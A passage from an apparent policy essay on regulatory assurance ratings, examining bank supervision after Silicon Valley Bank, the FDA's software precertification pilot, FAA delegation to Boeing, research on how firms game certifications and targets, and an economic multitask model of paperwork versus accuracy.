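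The bank also gamed its risk models, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. When the models gave unfavourable results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, it changed their assumptions instead of changing its business. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. Regulators sometimes *back-test* banks' risk models by comparing them with later losses, but they have few chances to find errors in a model of how depositors behave in a panic before those errors do harm.

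Even an earlier downgrade might have achieved little by itself. Losing well-managed status mainly restricts new businesses and acquisitions, while this bank was in danger because of bonds and deposits it already had. At the end of 2022, it reported equity of about $15 billion, but valuing all its securities at market prices would have reduced that to minus $3 billion. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed more capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

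Tarullo warns against reading too much into such cases. Investigators write reports about banks that failed, so the reports leave out the failures that good examiners prevented, and a decision that looks negligent afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. Even so, he doubts that supervision is effective enough, because Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, all among the country's 30 largest, failed within a few weeks of each other.

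### Do examiners grade paperwork?

Bank lobbyists had complained for years that examiners care too much about policies, procedures and documentation. American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* quotes one supporter of reform as saying that management has had "undue weight" in the overall rating. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. A judgement about governance is also more subjective than a capital ratio. The study by Beyhaghi and colleagues suggests that the same bank could get a different rating from a different examiner, so it is reasonable to question whether that rating should decide what the bank may buy.

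Silicon Valley Bank's failure seems to support the complaint, since examiners wrote findings about the bank's procedures while it became insolvent at market prices. Tarullo accepts that supervisors have sometimes focused too much on risk-management processes and too little on a bank's financial condition. He also thinks they should not dictate how a bank designs its governance or use their discretion to raise requirements that existing rules already set.

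Tarullo disagrees about the remedy, because the bank's reported finances looked healthy too. Its capital ratios were well above the minimum, largely because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it did not plan to sell. He thinks supervisors' main job today is to find practices that comply with the rules but defeat their purpose. That includes examining how banks make loans and whether their risk models are sound, since a bad loan or a bad model may look fine until the economy weakens. When regulators tell examiners to spend less time on "process", an outsider can't know whether they mean redundant forms or the testing of those models.

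An agency can also check whether examiners follow procedures more easily than it can judge how perceptive they are. Tarullo argues that senior officials can't easily know what an examiner missed inside a complicated bank, so they try to systematise the work. This can discourage examiners from using their own judgement and burden banks with unnecessary demands. Similarly, the American meat inspectors could check whether a plant was following its hazard plan but could not judge the plan. Many bank examiners also lack the expertise to judge a large bank's trading or models. The inspector general found this problem among the staff assigned to Silicon Valley Bank while it was still smaller and growing fast.

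Examiners also meet political resistance when the economy is strong. In January 2006 regulators proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would damage growth and held a hearing that September. More than 500 banks later failed, many after heavy losses on such loans. Even with more discretion or financial data, examiners would still have had to tell profitable banks to lend less.

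### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve changed its large-firm ratings first. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) report that its board approved the revisions by six votes to one on 5 November 2025, and that Barr, by then an ordinary governor, dissented. The change took effect on 16 January 2026. Previously, a firm lost its well-managed status if it received a deficient grade in any of the three components. A firm can now keep the status with one Deficient-1 grade if the other two components at least conditionally meet expectations. It still loses the status if it receives two Deficient-1 grades or a single Deficient-2.

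The new rule treats all three components alike, so it also helps a firm whose only deficiency is in capital or liquidity. Tarullo points out that a firm with deficient governance and controls can now legally be "well managed". The Federal Reserve also dropped its presumption that a Deficient-1 rating would lead to an enforcement action, and now decides case by case.

The Federal Reserve Board justified the change by saying that its experience since 2018 showed that a firm with one Deficient-1 was generally strong enough to withstand stress. It also said in its announcement (2025) that the new system would reflect banks' strength more accurately and fit better with the ratings of other banking organisations. Barr objected that the change would "weaken large bank oversight" and make the banking system more vulnerable, in remarks reproduced in FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating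 System for Large Financial Institutions*. The Risk.net article *Fed’s new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* estimated that the share of large firms classed as not well managed could fall to its lowest since at least 2020. Because the rating system changed, comparing that share before and after will show little about whether banks' controls improved.

Other changes affect how examiners gather evidence. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" mainly by its likelihood of causing material financial harm. Tarullo also reports that the Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%, and that since April 2026 examiners have needed specific approval before comparing the same practice across several banks. According to the Columbia slides, making fewer of these comparisons would save effort and avoid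 duplication, but the comparisons help examiners spot outliers early. Silicon Valley Bank was an outlier because of its exceptionally high share of uninsured deposits.

On 19 May 2026, the federal agencies' joint council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), proposed revising CAMELS itself. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) describes two main changes to the management component. Examiners would no longer give it "special consideration" when deciding the composite rating, and material financial risk would become the threshold for assigning management ratings. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) says the aim is to refocus the component on key risk-management issues. The public could comment until 17 August 2026.

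FFIEC (2026) supports the proposal, arguing that ratings should depend on what materially affects a bank's financial condition and risk, and should be easier for banks to understand. Some commenters think the proposal does not go far enough. Jauquet and colleagues report a worry, shared by Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, that the revised management component could still count a problem twice. For example, a bank that managed its cash badly might lose marks under both liquidity and management. Other commenters want a separate component for technology, or want small banks exempted from the changes. The Columbia slides, by contrast, defend examiners' judgement and argue that weak internal controls are an early warning, which would be a reason to act before the financial risk is obvious.

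In August 2022, the only deficient grade given to Silicon Valley Bank's holding company was a Deficient-1 for governance and controls, so under the 2025 rule the company would have counted as well managed. The bank itself would not have, because examiners had rated its management only "fair". Both had to count as well managed for the holding company to keep its wider powers. The proposed CAMELS threshold could weaken the safeguard that the bank's rating provides. To justify a "fair" rating under that threshold, examiners might have had to show in August 2022 that the bank's weak controls created a material financial risk, and they had largely failed to make that connection.

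## What happened when regulators certified the developer instead of the product?

A good rating makes it easier for a bank to expand, but examiners still look at its loans. US regulators of medical software and aircraft have gone further by letting a judgement about a firm's processes replace some of the checks on its products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) piloted this approach with software makers from 2017 to 2022 but did not adopt it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it routinely by authorising manufacturers' employees to certify work on its behalf.

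### Precertifying software makers

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device in the US. Under a 1976 law, the FDA reviews many such products before they go on sale. In 2017 the agency proposed an alternative. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Q&A on Precertification Pilot Program for Software Developers* explained that the FDA might certify companies that develop medical software instead of clearing their individual products.

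FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a scheme with four steps. The FDA would appraise the company's culture and processes, then decide whether each product needed review before sale. Products that needed review would get a shorter one, and the FDA would use data on their performance to verify that they remained safe and effective. Certification was conditional on the company keeping up its standards and continuing to monitor its products.

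The agency called the first step an Excellence Appraisal. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the appraisal covered 12 elements, from leadership and staffing to risk management, testing and the control of outside suppliers. FDA staff met a company's engineers, clinical experts and customer-service teams. They also examined the measures the company managed itself by, such as counts of complaints, defects and *rollbacks* (withdrawals of an update). The staff learned more from these measures than from written procedures alone. They distinguished companies that could show only that they followed their procedures from those that could cite a case where a measure had led them to improve a product.

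The FDA did not fix its criteria before the first appraisals because it did not want to constrain their design too early. It later concluded that the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. An FDA official said some companies had braced for an audit but found an appraisal "much more of a discussion", according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. Discussion is a good way to learn how companies work, but a regulator that granted faster approvals based on it would need answers it could check. The FDA could not make participants disclose more than existing law required.

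### A test with too few products

Nine companies took part, including Apple, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Samsung. The FDA stopped at nine because a law on government paperwork requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking the same questions of ten or more parties.

The FDA planned two tests of the appraisal. In the first, staff revisited products the agency had already reviewed to see whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the original paperwork. In the second, they would put together a mock application for a new product, using the appraisal and a shorter review, and compare it with the product's ordinary review. The FDA said in 2020 that it wanted to learn whether the new method gave an "equivalent basis" for a decision. Every product in the second test still had to pass the ordinary review before going on sale.

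The first test showed that reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept, or a detailed report that they could study alongside the product. A medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. It gave reviewers some reason to doubt the grade but too little evidence to form their own view.

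The second test had too few products because the FDA had limited it to De Novo classification, a procedure for new types of device that pose a low or moderate risk, and nine companies did not supply many of those. The agency decided that this was not the best way to test the idea. Its summaries of the two tests give no figures for how often the new method and the ordinary review led to the same decision.

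The pilot therefore never established the FDA's premise that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes results in safe and effective software. Even with more products, the nine companies would have been a poor test of that premise, because the FDA had designed the scheme for companies with a strong culture of quality. Appraising only good companies can't show whether the appraisal would catch a bad one. A better test would have appraised a wide range of companies and compared the results with later recalls and malfunctions.

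### Why the FDA stopped

The FDA said it stopped because the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing legal powers. American law sets requirements for types of device, while precertification was supposed to reward particular companies. If the FDA approved a precertified company's product through the De Novo procedure, it would have to set special rules for that type of device. Those rules would then apply to any equivalent device, so the FDA could not limit the reward to precertified companies.

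Changing the law would not have solved every problem, because the FDA also concluded that appraisals could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices that would need only an appraisal. A company may test its code well and still sell an app that gives patients bad advice because the medical idea behind the app is wrong.

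Supporters of precertification reasonably object that the existing system approves a fixed design. Citeline's opinion article *Digital Health Precertification* argues that this is too cumbersome for products that change continuously. Delay can also be dangerous when a company needs to fix a security hole. Bradley Thompson, an outside lawyer, told RAPS that the FDA wanted to learn more about software quality than product testing could show.

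The FDA's suggestion for the future was more modest than its original plan. It would appraise the processes a company uses for all its products, and focus individual reviews on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters specific to the device. This seems to be the soundest part of the idea, because companies could stop submitting the same description of their processes with every product, and nobody would have to infer from those processes that a treatment works. But even this approach "would require a legislative change", according to a July 2026 copy of the FDA's web page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*.

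### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA, unlike the FDA, has long had the legal power to rely on a manufacturer's staff. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, introduced in 2009, it authorises a unit within a company to carry out specified tasks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit has 1,400 employees, according to World of Aviation. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA. They use data from other Boeing engineers to decide whether the work complies with FAA rules. The FAA supervises and audits the unit, and can take tasks back.

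The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. It issues a separate *airworthiness certificate* for each finished aircraft to confirm that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA has too few engineers to repeat Boeing's work. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blogger's defence of the system, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has roughly 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. It adds that the FAA has historically assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to Boeing.

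Delegation also had a good record before the 737 MAX. DOT OIG, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, published a critical report on the aircraft's certification in February 2021 but began by noting that the FAA had "historically maintained an excellent safety record". That record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not how much delegation contributed, because safety also depends on pilots, airlines and mechanics. The staffing figures also support only part of the defenders' case. They show that the FAA has to rely on Boeing, but an agency with so few engineers may also struggle to judge whether Boeing is reliable.

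### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It used readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

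The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, and DOT OIG found that the agency and Boeing had both followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. DOT OIG blamed gaps in communication and FAA guidance that did not adequately address adding new technology to an old model, in this case one first certified in 1967. An international panel had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, criticizing the FAA for not being adequately aware of how MCAS worked (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The FAA could have judged Boeing's procedures fairly and still not have known what MCAS might do.

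Investigators also found that the people acting for the FAA were not independent enough of Boeing. The international panel referred to "undue pressures" on members of Boeing's unit, and DOT OIG concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure their independence. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency’s Employee Survey Records* (2020). Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that, HSToday reported, included allegations of pressure or interference, though the settlement does not prove them.

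The House Transportation Committee went further than the inspector general. Its report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by an agency that Boeing had captured, and argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. The crashes show that compliance was not enough, but not that the FAA's own engineers would have found the fault by doing more of the work, especially if Boeing concealed crucial information from the agency, as the committee's preliminary findings had said (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

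### Auditing the factory

In November 2019 the FAA took back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 after repeated production problems. A 2020 law required the FAA to limit companies' interference with employees who act on the agency's behalf. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined how well the agency was overseeing Boeing's factories.

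Over three years, the FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, though its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor that day. Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which take place only in the evening, at night or at weekends, when inspectors seldom visited. The FAA's audit database recorded a process only if the inspector found a fault in it, so the agency could not calculate how often a process failed. At one 787 plant, Boeing had data on which areas and shifts had to redo the most work, but inspectors assessing the plant's risks did not ask for it.

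The FAA depended heavily on what Boeing chose to report. Boeing had disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on file for those three years, partly because of a policy that waives fines for companies that promptly report and fix inadvertent violations. However, the FAA was weak at judging the explanations it received. At least three times, it accepted "program mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" as the root cause of repeated faults at a supplier. It then accepted a change to the supplier's inspection processes as the remedy, although this did not address the stated cause.

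The FAA's one audit of Boeing's *safety management system*, the company's process for finding and controlling hazards, came closest to an assurance rating. In June 2021, six months after Boeing put the system in place, the audit found no violations but suggested some improvements. Boeing later told DOT OIG that it handled violations found in its factories through a separate quality system, which did not connect with the safety system. The process the FAA audited therefore left out some of the most useful evidence about the company's safety.

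Members of Boeing's unit could also report being pressured, but Boeing and the FAA handled these reports slowly. Boeing at first took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. After it changed its procedures in June 2023, it did so within seven days, though often without the details the FAA needed. Of the 34 allegations DOT OIG reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average.

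### Giving the power back

In August 2023 FAA officials asked for permission to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had improved steadily. But DOT OIG analysed that official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per final inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three problems between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but that would not show that Boeing had improved either. For the 787, the FAA had completed only three inspections.

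Managers who supported the request did not know about the open investigations into pressure on Boeing's unit. When DOT OIG asked what criteria Boeing had to meet, the FAA replied that criteria existed but could not produce them. Evidence was available, but the FAA had no rule for how it should affect the decision, so an official's general impression was enough to start the process.

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. A photograph taken after repairs at Boeing's factory showed the plug without bolts in three places. The FAA refused to let Boeing expand 737 production until quality improved, and Fortune (2025) reported that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations, including those related to the blowout.

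The accident is a problem for critics of delegation as well as for Boeing, because the FAA itself had issued every airworthiness certificate for the 737 MAX since 2019, and its final check didn't catch the missing bolts. This gives some support to the agency's argument that its inspectors do more good earlier in production than at the end. But FAA managers had said that Boeing's unit was most likely to come under pressure at the final inspection, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate. While the FAA was doing these inspections, it made Boeing schedule them, so the company could no longer present an aircraft without notice and expect a quick answer.

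The FAA agreed to set "specific and measurable criteria" for returning the power to issue airworthiness certificates by 30 September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in a letter that this date was six months after the agency was due to decide whether to renew Boeing's entire delegation. The FAA renewed it in May 2025 for three years. From 29 September it let Boeing issue the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's unit and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that findings about production quality had been "comparable" over eight months whichever side issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

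Inspecting in alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better basis for the decision than the impression of 2023. Both sides inspected aircraft from the same factories in the same period, so if Boeing's staff had been routinely lenient, they should have reported fewer problems than the FAA's. But Boeing had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was comparing the results, and may have less reason now. The FAA's announcement also omits how many aircraft it compared and how many problems each side found, and does not mention the promised criteria.

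The comparison covered only finished aircraft, but the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS arose while it was certifying the design. In 2021, DOT OIG recommended that the agency update its rule on changes to existing aircraft models so that it covers new technology. That recommendation was still open in June 2026.

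## How do firms raise a grade without becoming more accurate?

A firm can earn a better grade than its usual conduct deserves by being careful only while somebody is watching, as Boeing had reason to be during the FAA's comparison. It can also adopt procedures it doesn't use, move effort to whatever counts towards the grade, or avoid finding faults that would lower it. Much of the research on these four kinds of gaming comes from hospitals and factories and concerns certificates, accreditation and performance targets. An assurance rating gives firms similar incentives, though the effects could be larger or smaller.

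### Procedures that stay on paper

To get a certificate under the environmental standard ISO 14001, a plant needs a written policy, targets, people responsible for meeting them and a programme of internal audits. A firm can put all of this in place before the auditor arrives and then run the plant as before, so the auditor sees a complete management system even though emissions haven't changed.

*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities. Decoupling here means that a firm obtains the certificate without implementing the standard well enough to get the intended results. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did perform better, but those that had implemented it badly did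 not, even though they held the same certificate. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the weak implementers as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

Weak implementation probably extended beyond one sample. Yin and Schmeidler, in *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, surveyed all US certificate holders and found that they had implemented the standard in very different ways. These differences affected how closely certification was linked to environmental results.

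Neither study can easily show that using the standard properly made a plant cleaner, since a well-run plant may be both cleaner and more conscientious about standards. This matters more for deciding whether to promote ISO 14001 than for deciding which plants to inspect. For inspections, a regulator only needs the certificate to identify the cleaner plants, and on average it didn't. Some of the weak implementers may also have intended to use their systems and lost interest. The certificate would be just as uninformative in that case, and an assessor who read only the manual would not notice that the system was no longer used. The FDA's appraisers looked for evidence of use as well as written procedures.

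### Care that lasts as long as the visit

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, sends its surveyors without notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether patients fared differently during these visits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, they studied admissions under Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during the survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

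Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. This is about one fewer death for every 550 admissions. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Adjusted for differences between patients, the fall there was 0.38 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small. Healthcare Dive also reported that a year of the same vigilance at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, but this assumes that staff could keep it up.

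The design is good because hospitals did not choose the week, which is why AcademyHealth compares it to a randomised trial. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, so hospitals don't seem to have got the result by turning patients away. The researchers attribute the result to staff taking more care when they know somebody is observing them. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. This explanation is plausible, but the study measured deaths, not what doctors and nurses did differently.

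If the explanation is right, the surveyors saw real care that was slightly better than the hospital normally provides. Nobody had to falsify anything, and the staff may not have been thinking about the accreditation at all. Care in the other weeks of the year did not change. A difference of 0.18 points would hardly distort a grade based on deaths, but surveyors also look at things that staff can change much faster than a death rate, such as whether they fill in charts promptly. AcademyHealth notes that hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness". With notice, a firm can do far more than concentrate harder. Southern Water's staff, for example, stopped the flow at treatment works before a sampler came.

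Some effects of inspection do last after the inspector leaves. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American manufacturing plants, which receive about 20,000 inspections a year under the Clean Air Act, cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after an inspection. The contrast may arise because a filter repaired because of a visit still works afterwards, whereas extra attention can stop as soon as the visitors leave.

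### Effort moved to whatever counts

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published yearly star ratings for the organisations that make up the National Health Service (NHS), known as trusts. It condensed about 50 measures, including a few "key targets", into one score. Managers of trusts that did badly on these measures were more likely to lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) collected findings from auditors, inspectors, doctors and a parliamentary committee on how trusts responded.

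Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust was close to 70%. Inspectors then looked at the distribution of response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as the times get longer. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had changed times of eight to nine minutes to eight minutes or less. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts.

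Changing a recorded time is misreporting, but trusts also had lawful ways to improve their figures. The rules for classifying calls were loose enough that some trusts classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than half. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where ambulances could reach more patients in time. This would have raised a trust's percentage while making rural patients wait longer.

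In the worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met the waiting-time target for new patients at its eye clinic by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Staff recorded on incident forms that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, and the real number was probably higher. An assessor checking the target would have found that the hospital had met it and that its figure was correct.

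A pass mark gives organisations below it a reason to improve, but it also lets those well above it get worse without penalty. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect. Ambulance trusts, for instance, aimed to reach 75% but not to exceed it. An assurance rating with only a few categories has the same weakness, because a company well inside the top category could drop some of its checks and stay there.

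Gaming does not account for everything that happened under the star ratings. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. The share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted the ratings. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Bevan and Hood were more cautious. They thought the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine or how much came at the expense of care that the targets left out.

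Patients could learn something about waiting times from a hospital's star rating, but very little about the quality of treatment. Bevan and Hood cite research by Rowan and colleagues, who found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

### Finding fewer faults

A firm can also get a cleaner record by looking less hard for faults. It might test fewer sites, set alarms to go off only in extreme cases, or make it unpleasant for staff to report problems. It might also find faults but leave some out of its reports, which would usually be misreporting. Either way, the assessor sees fewer faults, although the firm has as many as before. It may soon have more, because undetected faults don't get repaired.

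Suppose two plants each have 100 faults a year. One has good monitoring and finds 80 of them, while the other finds 20. A regulator who grades by recorded faults will think the careless plant is four times as good. Even if the careful plant reduced its actual faults to 30, it would record 24 of them at the same detection rate, and its record would still look worse than the other plant's 20.

The number of faults a firm records is the number it actually has multiplied by the share it finds. The regulator sees only the recorded number, so when that number falls, it can't tell whether the firm has fewer faults or is finding a smaller share of them unless it can independently estimate one of the two. A company that installs better sensors will probably report more faults the following year and receive a lower grade, so a manager who knows this may decide not to buy them.

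For an assurance rating, the most damaging kind of gaming is to stop looking for faults. Assurance is supposed to find them, so a rating that counts found faults against a firm discourages the work being graded. The hospital that delayed its follow-up appointments could still have worked out which patients were waiting, and a plant that ignores its environmental manual can start using it. But a firm that has stopped looking doesn't know what is wrong with its operations, and nobody else does either. An auditor won't discover the problem by comparing the firm's reports with its internal records, because the two will agree.

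Bevan and Hood's evidence concerns organisations that reported too few faults. Much of the data behind the star ratings came from the trusts themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2004–05, official figures showed that emergency departments dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Patients may misremember their waits, but probably not by enough to explain the 19-point gap. The survey suggests that part of the improvement was real, since the share of patients reporting a wait of under four hours had risen from 69% two years earlier.

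Spot checks of the records supported this. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, checked waiting-list data at 41 trusts. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The National Audit Office had already reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation. Outside pressure exposed five of the nine cases, and the trusts identified the other four themselves.

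Auditors could find these errors because they could compare the published figures with hospital records. It is much harder to show that a firm has searched too little for faults, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to compare. Researchers would need a second measure of the same faults from a source the firm doesn't control, as the patient survey provided for waiting times.

Some organisations report their own failures. In 2000 St George's, a hospital trust in London, twice drew attention to a run of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it suspended the operations before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Bevan and Hood call such organisations "saints". They worry that targets gradually turn honest organisations into gamers, as managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. St George's had no star rating in 2000, and the later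 ratings would not have counted the transplant deaths. If they had, the trust could have lost stars because of figures it had volunteered.

If regulators rewarded firms for the number of faults they report, firms could raise their grades by filling their reports with trivial faults.

### When self-policing was more than symbolic

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that voluntarily reports its own violation can have the penalty reduced or waived if it commits to policing itself in future, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*. This makes reporting a violation less costly than hiding it, at least for some firms. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) asked whether companies that reported themselves were policing themselves well or only trying to reduce their penalties.

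Toffel and Short found that regulators treated a self-report as a good sign and shifted enforcement to other firms. The companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The researchers concluded that these companies had deserved the lighter treatment.

The improvement in environmental performance is more convincing than the improvement in compliance. Regulators who inspect a firm less often tend to find fewer violations even if nothing has changed, and studies of compliance have to allow for this. Less frequent inspection does not itself reduce pollution. In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short reported that facilities that had committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

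That version also found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean compliance records, and none among those with a troubled history. The policy may have had some effect at the troubled facilities that the data could not show. Even so, a regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that confessed would have had no good evidence that this was safe for the companies most likely to cause harm.

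In their other study, on when self-regulation becomes more than symbolic, Short and Toffel looked at hundreds of industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Plants that had promised to police themselves complied better, but only under certain conditions. Short told Stanford Social Innovation Review that regulators could influence those conditions, and that monitoring firms worked better than warning them about penalties. This makes sense if the danger is that a firm makes a promise and then forgets about it. A regulator who keeps visiting will notice, whereas a warning may only persuade the firm to make the promise.

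Evidence on hospital accreditation is mixed, but more favourable than the study of survey weeks might suggest. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, covered 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen found a positive effect, five did not, and none found that accreditation did harm overall. Some found that patients were less likely to die at hospitals that complied closely with the standards than at those that complied poorly. But these studies came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and a well-run hospital may find it easier both to comply and to keep patients alive.

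Accreditation did less well in Mexico. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) tracked hospitals over time and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but they were less confident of that explanation because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

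The American plants that improved had earned their reputation by admitting a specific violation, which at least showed that they had found one, whereas the weak ISO 14001 implementers had shown only that somebody had written a manual. The plants' past records also helped to show whether the admission meant much. Continued inspection seems to have mattered as well. Short and Toffel found in two studies that regulators rewarded firms for reporting themselves by watching them less, although being watched made firms more likely to keep their promises.

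## When does a rating make gaming pay?

A firm gains from gaming a rating when a better grade is worth more to it than the effort of getting it plus any useful work neglected along the way. Economists have analysed this trade-off in simple models of workers' pay, pollution inspections and decisions based on data. Assurance ratings are similar, though the models weren't designed for them, because the regulator rewards what it can see in the hope of getting something it can't.

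### When paperwork competes with accuracy

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can't measure them all equally well. They began with a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A regulator that grades assurance has a similar problem, because it can inspect a firm's documents more easily than it can tell whether the firm's figures are right.

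To apply the model to a rating, let *a* be the effort a firm spends on making its figures accurate, and *g* the effort it spends on documentation for the assessor. Suppose the total cost to the firm is

a²/2 + g²/2 + ag/2.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the one before. The last term makes each kind of work more expensive as the firm does more of the other, because both need the same staff. An extra unit of accuracy work therefore costs a + g/2, and an extra unit of documentation costs g + a/2. The firm does more of each kind of work until the next unit would cost more than it earns.

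If each unit of accuracy work earns the firm 0.4 and documentation earns nothing, the firm does no documentation and sets a = 0.4. If a new rating then makes each unit of documentation worth 1, the firm raises g to 1. With the staff that busy, even the first unit of accuracy work costs 0.5 but still earns only 0.4, so a falls to 0. The firm puts in more effort than before the rating, but none of it goes into getting the figures right.

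A smaller reward for documentation displaces less accuracy work. If documentation earns 0.5 a unit, the firm does some accuracy work (a = 0.2) and some documentation (g = 0.4), and it stops accuracy work only when the reward for documentation reaches 0.8. The regulator could instead keep that reward at 1 and double the reward for accuracy to 0.8, which would bring a back to 0.4. But a regulator that could measure accuracy well enough to do this would hardly need to grade documents. If it can't measure accuracy, it has to lower the reward for documentation.

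Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for how far to lower it. With the costs in this example, the best reward for a unit of documentation is

(D − A/2) / (1 + ¾rσ²).

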